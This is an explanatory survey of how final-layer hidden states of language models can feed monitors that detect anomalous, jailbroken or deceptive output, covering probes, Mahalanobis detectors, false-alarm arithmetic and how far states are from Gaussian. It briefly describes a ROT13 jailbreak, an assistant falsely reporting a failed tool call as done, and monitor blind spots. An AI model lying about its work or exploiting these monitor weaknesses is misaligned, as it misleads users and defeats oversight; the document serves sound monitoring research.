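# Final-layer representation geometry as a signal for monitoring language model behavior

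## The final layer of a language model and how a monitor is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each choice, its final layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, the final hidden state, which determines the probability of every possible next token. Companies often run monitors alongside these models to catch dangerous or dishonest output. Most monitors analyze the text, but some researchers use the final hidden states instead. If the states from ordinary conversations occupy a recognizable region, with a center and a typical spread in each direction, then a state outside that region, or in a suspicious part of it, may indicate output that someone should review.

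Final-layer representation geometry is the study of the shape formed by a language model's final-layer vectors. Researchers hope to use statistics of this shape to detect anomalous, jailbroken or deceptive generations. Published results are hard to compare because papers differ in which vector they use, which behavior they target and how they measure success.

### From a token to a probability

Take the last token of a prompt. The model looks the token up in a table and retrieves its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d$ usually in the thousands. A stack of blocks then works on that vector. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many of these experiments, has 32 blocks. Each one has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes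 an update and adds it to what is already there. In the notation of *Loopback Transformer* (2026),

$$h_{s+1} = h_s + \delta_s = h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{s} \delta_i ,$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\delta_i$ the update from step $i$. A hidden state is the value of this running sum at one token position after one layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it the same way: the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward steps so far.

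*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the running sum grows as updates accumulate, so each new update is small relative to the total. The last hidden state therefore still contains the early layers' contributions, mixed with those of later layers. Not every current model keeps a single running vector. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens it into several parallel vectors and uses learned weights to mix them between blocks. In such a model, "the hidden state after layer 20" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies which vector or mixture to use.

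After the last block comes the final normalization, which throws away the vector's length. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, give the formula for RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{mean}(x^2)}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In two dimensions, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) is twice as long and also becomes (0.85, 1.13). Every output has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the normalized states lie on a sphere, which a learned scaling of each coordinate then stretches into an ellipsoid.

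The model finally multiplies the normalized state by the unembedding matrix $W$, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the model draws its next token from them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write the steps from normalization to probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$, where $h_L$ is the state after the last block. The new token then goes in at the bottom of the stack, and the process repeats.

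### What "last-layer features" can mean

The phrase covers at least two different vectors at a single position. Finlayson and colleagues use "final hidden state" for the vector after normalization and scaling, while Mishra and colleagues use $h_L$ for the vector before normalization. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for a widely used model library, warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states may not match the output named "last hidden state", because some models normalize one of them before returning it. Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates*, from another library, has separate options for states with and without the final normalization. The difference matters to a monitor. If jailbroken prompts produced unusually long vectors, a detector could use that length only if it read the states before normalization.

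Token position matters at least as much. A chat model wraps the user's message in a template, fixed tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, so "the last prompt token" may be the user's last word or the last token of the template. Mishra and colleagues tried both positions with Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's hidden states at every layer with the average states of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts. They ran it on reworded requests in 15 models and allowed it as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced. In the median model, it caught 23% of harmful prompts at the end of the user's instruction and 44% at the end of the template.

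The model has read the complete request by both positions, so missing text cannot explain the gap. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post by the researchers who devised Latent Guard, offers the explanation that states at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while states at the end of the template cluster by whether the model will refuse it. This is plausible because the model produces the first word of its reply from the final hidden state at the end of the template.

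Each generated token has its own final hidden state, so a 300-token answer yields 300 of them. A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but it has no access to what the model goes on to write. A monitor that reads the answer may detect the answer in the tokens themselves rather than the assessment that produced it. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of hazard assessment in a model that takes images as well as text, recorded feed-forward activations at the first answer token and found a balanced accuracy of 0.661 at the first layer, where chance was 0.250. That token was itself the answer, so accuracy was above chance even though no assessment had taken place at that layer. At the last prompt token, the same layer was at chance.

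A monitor that reads many positions has to combine their scores, which is called pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual methods: the score at the last token, the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the highest mean within a sliding window, or a weighted sum that favors high-scoring tokens. If one token in a 200-token answer scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05, the maximum is 10, and the best ten-token window scores 1. Averaging therefore hides a brief signal, while the maximum depends entirely on one token, even if that token is an outlier.

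No single pooling method works best for every task. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than max pooling did in all three of their models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores text for environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the other two. The choice of which tokens to include can matter too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) dropped template tokens from one of their datasets after noticing that they made up 53% of a training example and diluted the pooled signal because they were identical in every example.

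A monitor can read the final-layer states of the model that is writing, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them, or it can pass the finished transcript to a second model and read that model's states. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. Their distance-based detector reads the final layer of a guard model, a separate language model that they had trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Combined with the guard model's own verdict, the detector caught 44.8% of unsafe conversations when it used the last token, 40.6% with the maximum and 39.3% with the mean. On the same network before guard training, the three methods scored within a point of each other. The researchers' explanation is that guard training works through the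 last token and so enriches that state. These results come from a trained classifier's final layer and may not carry over to the final layer of the monitored chatbot.

A second model's states can reflect only what the transcript reveals. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. On full test sets, the other model's states did about as well. But the models agreed on which questions they got right roughly 75 to 80% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual recall and none for mathematics. So a model's states contain some information that another model's states lack, at least for factual recall, but it barely affects results on ordinary test sets. *Activation Monitoring*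 found that the errors of probes on a model's own states were uncorrelated with those of classifiers that read the text, which is a practical reason to keep both kinds of monitor.

### Unusual, harmful and dishonest

An anomalous generation differs from a monitor's reference data, so the same generation can be anomalous for one monitor and normal for another. A jailbroken generation complies with a request that the model should have refused, because a prompt got around its safety training. A deceptive generation misleads the reader about something on which the model had the correct information, so an honest mistake is not deceptive.

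MOOD, a benchmark built by Feng and colleagues, includes a knock-knock joke in Swahili about a banana and an orange. The conversation is highly anomalous compared with a reference set of English conversations, but it is neither harmful nor dishonest. In another MOOD conversation, the user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, encoding the question in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and the assistant answers when it should have refused. This is a jailbreak, but the answer need not contain any lies. Jailbreaks can also look ordinary. Some of the prompts that Mishra and colleagues used wrap a harmful request in a respectable-sounding argument, in plain English.

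In the deceptive example, a user asks for a gym playlist. The assistant calls the playlist function, gets an error message, and replies that the playlist is ready. The request is harmless and nobody is attacking the model. The reply is word for word what an honest assistant would have written if the call had succeeded. MOOD treats the case as anomalous because its training data contains no failed calls, but the case would be ordinary in a product where tools fail every day.

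Bajwa and Poesio tested on AI Liar, a dataset of 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are byte-for-byte identical in both versions. Only the background information in the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the top of the conversation) makes the answer true in one version and a lie in the other. A monitor that reads only the answer therefore cannot tell the two versions apart. Hidden states over the answer might still differ, since attention carries the background information into them.

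### Anomaly detectors and probes

An anomaly detector needs only normal examples, so it can catch failures that developers did not foresee, which are the ones that worry them most. Feng and colleagues, for instance, fitted a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to their guard model's final-layer states on safe conversations. They scored each new conversation by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average in units of the usual spread. However, a large distance does not explain why the state is unusual. The Swahili joke and a new kind of attack can both score high, and a lie in familiar phrasing can score low.

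A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled states, such as those from honest and deceptive answers. It is often just a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. Its score is meant to track the property of interest, but the fitting procedure will use any feature that separates the two classes. If the deceptive examples in the training set are also longer or more theatrical, the probe may pick up length or theatricality. The labels also cover only failures that somebody has already thought of.

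### Hits, false alarms and rare events

Either kind of monitor produces a score, and an operator has to choose the threshold above which a generation is flagged. Recall is the share of unsafe generations that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of safe ones that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of safe test conversations exceeded it. There were 2,160 such conversations, so the threshold depends on the roughly 22 that scored highest.

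The guard model and distance detector together reached an average recall of about 45% at that setting, but recall was 88% for replies that try to control the user and under 3% for lies about failed function calls. Suppose a service uses a monitor with these average figures on one million generations, of which 100 are unsafe. The monitor catches 45 and misses 55. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe generations, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 45 of the 10,044 flags, or about 0.45%, are correct, so a reviewer would read about 220 flagged generations for each unsafe one found.

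In general, if $\pi$ is the share of generations that are unsafe, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} .$$

When failures are rare, $f$ dominates the result. For half the flags in this example to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22,000. If instead one generation in a hundred were unsafe, about 31% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Even in the rare case, a flagged generation is about 45 times as likely to be unsafe as one picked at random, which is good enough for choosing what to send to a slower, more expensive check but nowhere near good enough for blocking users.

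Many papers report neither figure and instead give the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. As Bajwa and Poesio note, the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing monitors that use different scales. It also does not change with the proportion of unsafe examples. A monitor can have the same AUROC on a test set that is half unsafe and in a service where one generation in 10,000 is unsafe, although almost all of its flags in the service would be false.

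The AUROC is also the average recall over all possible false positive rates. Rates below 1%, where a busy service would have to operate, contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which detects jailbreaks from changes in a model's uncertainty as it processes text, reports a mean AUROC of 0.941 for its best feature on Llama-3.1-8B. If safe and unsafe scores both followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to a recall of about 45% at a 1% false positive rate. The monitor in the example above has these same rates, and more than 99 out of 100 of its flags are wrong. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the actual recall could be higher or lower, and it can't be calculated from the AUROC alone.

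Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can differ in how many harmful prompts they catch at a given false positive rate. On Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts, a linear probe at the end of the instruction had an AUROC of 0.809, and Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had 0.811. When both were set to the false positive rate of the models' own refusals, about 4.5% in the median model, the probe caught 31.5% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5%.

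## How close final-layer states are to a Gaussian distribution

A Mahalanobis detector, like the one Feng and colleagues fitted to their guard model, describes ordinary states by their mean and their covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. These fully specify a Gaussian distribution, but other distributions can have features that they don't capture. How far an operator can trust the detector's scores therefore depends on how close the states are to Gaussian. Several groups have studied this, though most checked a weaker property than the one the detector relies on.

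### Bell-shaped coordinates, joint normality and mixtures

"Hidden states are Gaussian" can mean that each coordinate has a bell-shaped histogram. It can also mean that the vectors are jointly Gaussian, so every weighted sum of their coordinates has a bell-shaped histogram too, or that the vectors form a mixture of Gaussian clouds, perhaps one for each likely next token.

A small example shows how much the first two meanings differ. If we draw $x$ from a standard bell curve and toss a fair coin, setting $y = x$ on heads and $y = -x$ on tails, then both numbers follow a standard bell curve and their correlation is zero. Yet every point $(x, y)$ lies on one of two diagonal lines, and $x + y$ is exactly zero half the time, which could not happen if the sum followed a bell curve. A Gaussian fitted to these points is a round cloud. Under that fit, the point (1, 0), which can never occur, has a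 Mahalanobis distance of 1, while (2, 2), which can occur, has a distance of 2.83, so a detector using this distance would flag (2, 2) first.

Mixtures cause a similar problem. Suppose normal states form two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1, centered at −3 and 3. Their overall mean is 0, so a single fitted Gaussian gives a state at 0 the lowest possible anomaly score, even though such states are about 45 times rarer than states at either center. The claim that states form a mixture is useful only if it specifies what the clouds correspond to, because enough small clouds can imitate almost any distribution.

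### The limit that normalization imposes

The architecture rules out exact joint normality for states taken after the final normalization. After RMSNorm, the squared coordinates of the normalized vector $\hat{x}$ add up to $d$ (leaving aside the tiny constant $\varepsilon$). The learned scaling then gives the final hidden state $h_i = \gamma_i \hat{x}_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is the factor for coordinate $i$. Substituting $\hat{x}_i = h_i / \gamma_i$ yields

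$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{h_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2 = d ,$$

the equation of an ellipsoid that extends $|\gamma_i|\sqrt{d}$ from its center along axis $i$. In two dimensions, scaling factors of 2 and 0.5 turn the normalized vector (0.85, 1.13) into (1.70, 0.57), and $(1.70/2)^2 + (0.57/0.5)^2$ equals 2, apart from rounding.

A draw from a Gaussian with some variance in every direction has zero probability of landing exactly on a given surface. Normalized states always lie on one, since the first 4,095 coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional state determine the last one except for its sign. Training cannot remove this constraint. LayerNorm adds another by subtracting the average of the coordinates before scaling, which makes them sum to zero. It may also add a learned bias, which shifts the ellipsoid's center.

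Finlayson and colleagues confirmed that real models satisfy the constraint closely. The unembedding matrix maps the ellipsoid of states to an ellipsoid of logits, so they could test the constraint on output probabilities from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. Each model's own outputs fitted its ellipsoid better than the other models' outputs did, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it. The constant $\varepsilon$ lets states fall slightly inside the surface, but this effect shrinks as models get larger.

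None of this applies to states taken before the final normalization, whose length can vary. They could in principle be Gaussian, so whether they are has to be measured.

### Why a Gaussian can still fit well

In high dimensions, a Gaussian cloud is nearly a spherical shell. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. If each were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, its square would have mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length of the vector would have mean 4,096 and variance 8,192, a standard deviation of about 90. The length would be about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and nearly every draw would fall between 62 and 66. Hardly any draws would land near the center, even though the density is highest there, because the center contains so little volume. RMSNorm would change the length of such a vector by about 1%.

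The histogram of each coordinate can also look Gaussian when all the vectors lie on a sphere. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardized value, measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. For points spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate has a kurtosis of $3d/(d+2)$, or 2.9985 when $d$ is 4,096.

This calculation assumes that all 4,096 directions have equal variance. If 50 directions shared all the variance equally, a Gaussian's squared length would vary by 20% instead of 2%, and forcing every state to the same length would distort the distribution much more.

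### Measurements of single coordinates

The early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words rather than writing text from left to right. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, collected 224,970 token vectors from 4,000 sentences and compared eleven of the 768 coordinates with a bell curve on quantile plots. All eleven matched well. Across all coordinates, skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) averaged 0.006 and kurtosis averaged 3.96. But the standard deviation across coordinates was 0.59 for skewness and 3.38 for kurtosis, so some coordinates must have been far from normal. Because the covariances between coordinates were small, the researchers conjectured that BERT's coordinates behave roughly like independent normal variables. That doesn't follow, because coordinates can have zero covariance and still depend on each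 other completely, as the two in the coin-toss example do.

Most of the evidence for models that generate text consists of plots from the middle of the network. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plotted values from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of the 32 blocks in Llama-3-8B. Values entering the attention and feed-forward steps looked Gaussian, with some outliers, while values inside those steps looked Laplacian, a shape with a sharper peak and heavier tails. *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) also found that states entering the feed-forward step in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B had a single peak and were approximately Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers.

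Devoto and colleagues also used a formula based on the Gaussian approximation to predict which stored tokens a model would attend to later, and discarded the rest to save memory. Discarding half of the stored entries lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of long inputs only from 95.3 to 94.7. A Gaussian is evidently good enough for ranking tokens by importance. But the formula uses the states only through one weighted sum at a time, so its success is weak evidence about their joint distribution or their extreme tails.

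Results from middle layers may not hold at the final layer. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compared how far each layer moves the hidden state on 100 passages. In every architecture tested, the final layer tended to move it further than the middle layers did.

Formal tests of single values seem to give conflicting results. Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a sample and a bell curve, to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. The paper reports that 27 of 32 layers failed at the 5% level but also lists six that passed, so one of the counts is wrong. The last layer is not among the six. If every layer were Gaussian, we would expect one or two failures by chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) used the same test with a tolerance of 10%, on the grounds that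 perfect normality is too strict a standard for real data. In GPT-2, nearly all neurons passed at every depth, and kurtosis moved toward 3 in later layers.

The two studies used different models and different standards for counting a distribution as Gaussian. With 1,000 samples, a gap of about 0.04 between the cumulative distributions fails the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, while a 10% tolerance would allow a gap of 0.1. That tolerance is generous enough to pass a Laplace distribution, whose largest gap from a Gaussian with the same variance is about 0.06. Yet a Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6, and values more than four standard deviations from its mean are about 55 times as common as in a Gaussian. An anomaly detector depends on those rare values, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very sensitive to them.

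### Tests of joint normality

*scikit-covtest* (2026), a software package for testing covariance matrices, includes three tests for whether vectors are jointly Gaussian: Mardia's, Henze and Zirkler's, and Royston's. Mardia's is the most relevant to a monitor because its kurtosis statistic is the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance, so it checks the spread of the scores that a detector uses.

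These tests work poorly at the scale of a language model. All three need more than slightly more samples than dimensions, unless the researcher first reduces the dimensions or regularizes the covariance matrix. *QAEncoder* (2024), a study of text embeddings, found that the Henze–Zirkler test often rejected vectors drawn from a true 768-dimensional Gaussian when the sample was too small. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), which works with image features, argues that with very large samples, Mardia's test rejects even mild deviations that have no practical effect. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not run a normality test on BERT.

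No published study appears to have run a joint normality test on the final-layer states of a current language model. Examining the Mahalanobis distances directly would be more informative than a yes-or-no test. On the data used for fitting, the squared distances average $d$ by construction, whatever the distribution, but their standard deviation equals $\sqrt{2d}$ (about 90 for 4,096 dimensions) only if the kurtosis matches a Gaussian's. A researcher could plot the distances of held-out states from normal behavior against the values that a Gaussian predicts. *QAEncoder* used this kind of plot for its embeddings, along with tests of each coordinate.

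### How the shape changes near the output

Two studies from September 2026 tracked the overall shape of the states from layer to layer. In one of them, *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of animals, cities or foods. They rescaled every token's state to the same length and measured how far the points were from an even spread over a sphere. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, OpenLLaMA-13B and Cerebras-GPT-13B, this distance shrank in the middle layers and grew again near the output. Sentences from children's books gave a similar pattern. The effect was weaker in the Qwen2.5 family, especially in its smaller models. The researchers caution that a smaller distance does not mean the states ever become uniform.

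If vectors drawn from a Gaussian with zero mean and equal variance in every direction are rescaled to a common length, they are spread uniformly over a sphere. The rise near the output therefore suggests that final-layer states are further from this kind of Gaussian than middle-layer states are. They could still follow a Gaussian with a nonzero mean or unequal variances, which is what a Mahalanobis detector fits.

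The other study, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether distances between token states resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Any four states can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the researchers added the distances within the two pairs. They then took half the difference between the two largest sums and divided it by the largest distance in the set. A perfect tree scores zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median score fell from about 0.995 in the middle layers to between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer, depending on the dataset. The median fell in all ten models on all four datasets.

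The formula cannot produce a value of 0.995, because the triangle inequality limits it to at most 0.5. Some authors double the score, but that still gives at most about 0.59 for the ordinary straight-line distances Yang and colleagues used. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the shift toward trees is worth checking but not established. Even if confirmed, it would not be evidence against a Gaussian, because an evenly spread Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions is also very tree-like by this measure. Independent draws from it are all about the same distance apart, so the three sums nearly match and the score is close to zero.

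### Clusters by next token

We have good reason to expect a mixture at the final layer. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows that next-token training pulls each hidden state toward the unembedding vector of the token that came next and away from those of other tokens, so states that precede the same token should cluster together. In image classifiers, this process can shrink the final-layer vectors of each class almost to a single point late in training, which is called neural collapse.

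Language modeling does not meet the conditions under which collapse normally occurs. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens, far more than the models had dimensions. Some tokens were far more frequent than others, and the same text could continue in several ways. More than half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma. Identical contexts produce identical states, so no model could separate these states into clusters by next token. Clusters tightened as models grew and trained for longer, but they did not collapse completely.

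Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured clustering in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The main results are for the second-to-last layer. Abrahao grouped states by the token that followed and split their total variance into three parts: variation among states that precede the same token, differences between tokens within a broad category, and differences between categories. The first part made up 79 to 91% of the total in 13 models and 69% in GPT-2 XL, whose category centers almost line up. In Pythia-6.9B, the three shares were 88.5%, 5.1% and 6.4%.

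Clusters can be well separated even when a large share of the variance lies within them. If 85% of the variance were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, and the remaining 15% separated the cluster centers, two typical centers would be almost 20 standard deviations apart along the line joining them. The figures do rule out collapse, because most of the variation in a state remains after the next token is known.

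Abrahao explains why some of this variation has to exist. When a model chooses between "he" and "she", the odds depend only on the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Since the odds change with context, the hidden states must vary along the direction of that difference. Abrahao proved a minimum for this variation when the choice is between two tokens. The measured variation exceeded the minimum for all 286 token pairs tested in four models, typically by a factor of about 21.

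Clustering algorithms can also exaggerate how clustered the states are. Abrahao generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real states but no linguistic structure, and ran the same algorithm on both. The separation between clusters was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large in the real states as in the artificial data. This is a strict comparison because the covariance already reflects some of the real clustering. Still, distinct clusters are weak evidence for a mixture when the algorithm finds similar ones in data from a single Gaussian.

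Clustering also depends on the training stage and the architecture. In Pythia, differences between broad categories accounted for a peak of 15 to 21% of variance within the first thousand training steps, then fell to about 6% and partly recovered in most model sizes. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that in artificial languages such clusters appear early and then dissolve. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) changed the attention mechanism and found that states preceding different tokens became more separated. A reference distribution fitted to one checkpoint may therefore not suit the next.

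There is evidence that final-layer states cluster by next token, but not that each cluster is Gaussian. The closest result is from *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which measured GPT-2 on texts about one concept at a time, but only for single neurons.

### Thresholds and rankings without normality

If states are jointly Gaussian and the fitted mean and covariance are accurate, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. An operator can then look up a threshold in a table. For 4,096 dimensions and a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is about 4,310.

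Small departures from normality can make this threshold unreliable. Suppose each state is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random factor, so that lengths vary by about 5% from state to state. Each coordinate then has a kurtosis of about 3.03, and its histogram looks Gaussian. But the factor scales all 4,096 coordinates together, so the standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 90 to about 420, and roughly 30% of ordinary states exceed the threshold instead of 1%. If states were instead spread uniformly over a sphere, their squared distance would always be 4,096, and none would exceed the threshold.

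*Mahalanobis++* (2025) similarly found that the features of two image classifiers, SwinV2-B and DeiT3, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, as did those of other image models on which Mahalanobis detection worked badly. In a model on which it worked well, the lengths of the feature vectors varied roughly as a Gaussian would predict. The paper proposes normalizing the features before fitting. A language model's final normalization already does something close to this, which is a reason to try a detector on states taken after it. However, the detector would then miss any warning carried by the length.

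Rankings are more robust than tabulated thresholds. If a distribution has heavy tails but its density still falls steadily outward in ellipsoidal layers, a larger Mahalanobis distance always means a rarer state, so the order of the scores remains correct. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) reports that distances computed from welding measurements did not follow the chi-squared distribution but still ranked faulty welds above normal ones with a high AUROC. A gap between clusters is more damaging because a state in the gap can score lower than an ordinary one, and changing the threshold does not correct the order.

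An operator can also set the threshold from data, as Feng and colleagues did with their safe test conversations. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak monitor, fits Gaussians to hidden states after reducing their dimensions. To select which layers to use, it draws a boundary at the distance that contains 90% of its malicious examples, without using a chi-squared table. To set a false positive rate in a similar way, an operator can score 999 safe conversations that were not used to fit the detector and take the tenth-highest score as the threshold. A new safe conversation from the same source then has a 1% chance of exceeding it, whatever the shape of the distribution. That 1% is an average over possible samples of 999, and the rate for any one sample typically differs from it by about 0.3 percentage points.

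The method requires new conversations to resemble the old ones, and it needs a lot of data when the target rate is very low. For the earlier example's rate of 1 in 22,000, an operator needs at least 22,000 safe conversations to set a threshold by counting, and several times as many for a stable estimate. An operator with fewer would have to extrapolate using the extreme tail of a fitted curve, where there is the least evidence for the Gaussian approximation.

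## How unevenly final-layer states are spread

In most language models, a Gaussian fitted to the hidden states is centered well away from the origin and is much wider in some directions than in others. Researchers call this anisotropy. Isotropic states would be centered on the origin, with equal variance in every direction. States can depart from isotropy in several ways, and a measure that detects one of them can miss another.

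### Offset, unequal variance and outlier coordinates

States have a shared offset when their mean is far from the origin compared with the distances between the states. They then all point in roughly the same direction, and researchers often describe them as lying in a narrow cone. Researchers usually measure the offset by the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of states. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Without an offset, the mean similarity is about zero.

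Subtracting the mean removes the offset, but the states may still vary far more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix give the variance along $d$ perpendicular directions, called principal components. Researchers often condense them into an effective dimension. One version counts the components needed to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 98%. Another is

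$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} ,$$

which equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. The two versions can differ enormously. If one direction out of 4,096 had half the variance and the rest shared the other half equally, the formula would give about 4, while the 98% count would be 3,933.

Some models also have outlier coordinates, which are entries of the vector that are much larger than the rest in nearly every state. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so researchers can calculate each coordinate's share of the mean cosine. In GPT-2's final layer, one coordinate out of 768 contributes about 76% of the expected cosine between two random tokens, according to a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel cited in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific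 Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026).

A single coordinate can have this much influence because cosines depend on squares. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional state always equals 64, and the others are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The large coordinate contributes about half of the squared length, so random pairs have a cosine of about 0.5 even though their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated. Normalization also makes the other coordinates depend on the large one. If the large coordinate rose by 10%, the vector would become about 5% longer, and RMSNorm would shrink every other coordinate by about 5%.

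Adler and colleagues looked for coordinates whose typical size was more than 15 times the median in at least one layer. They found 10 in GPT-2, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 in Qwen-3-14B. Across five models, such coordinates made up 0.3% to 1.3% of the total.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared middle layers of Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, which both have 4,096-dimensional states. Random pairs of states had a mean cosine of 0.99 in both models, but covering 98% of the variance took two components in Qwen3-8B, the fewest the procedure allowed, and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. The cosine shows that deviations from the mean are small in both models, but not how many directions they occupy.

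A few very long states can also make the effective dimension low. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in GPT-2 the first token of a text has a far longer hidden state than later tokens. If one state in 1,000 were 100 times as long as the others, it would account for about 91% of the total squared length. A covariance matrix estimated from all positions may therefore mostly describe first tokens. A monitor that reads only the last token of a conversation avoids this problem if its reference data also come from last tokens.

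### How an offset raises cosine similarity

Suppose each state is the mean $\mu$ plus a deviation $e$ that is $r$ times as long as the mean, and that the deviations are perpendicular to the mean and to each other. The dot product of two states is then $|\mu|^2$, because all the other terms are zero. Each state has a squared length of $(1 + r^2)|\mu|^2$, so

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{|\mu|^2}{(1 + r^2)\,|\mu|^2} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2} .$$

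Deviations as long as the mean give a cosine of 0.5, and deviations a tenth as long give 0.99. The assumption about right angles is mild, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The average cosine over all pairs doesn't depend on this assumption if all the states have the same length.

Adler and colleagues published figures that can be put into this formula. For each model, they averaged the states of each of the 1,000 most frequent token types (vocabulary entries) over a large sample of web text. In GPT-2, after the last block and before the final normalization, the mean of these averages had a length of 379, and a typical token type's average was 115 away from that mean. The ratio $r$ is therefore 0.30, which gives a cosine of about 0.92. For Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 424 and 281, so $r$ is 0.66 and the cosine is about 0.70.

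These values describe averages per token type. Averaging cancels the differences between contexts, so single states lie further from the mean and have lower cosines with each other. Adler and colleagues also estimated that token type accounts for about 25% of the variance between states near the end of GPT-2 and 15% in Gemma-2's deep layers. Dividing $r^2$ by these shares gives mean cosines for single states of about 0.74 in GPT-2 and 0.26 in Gemma-2. This correction is rough, because the variance shares weight every coordinate equally and do not come from exactly the same layer as the ratios. But it suggests that a model whose token-type averages form a narrow cone may have single states that are spread quite widely.

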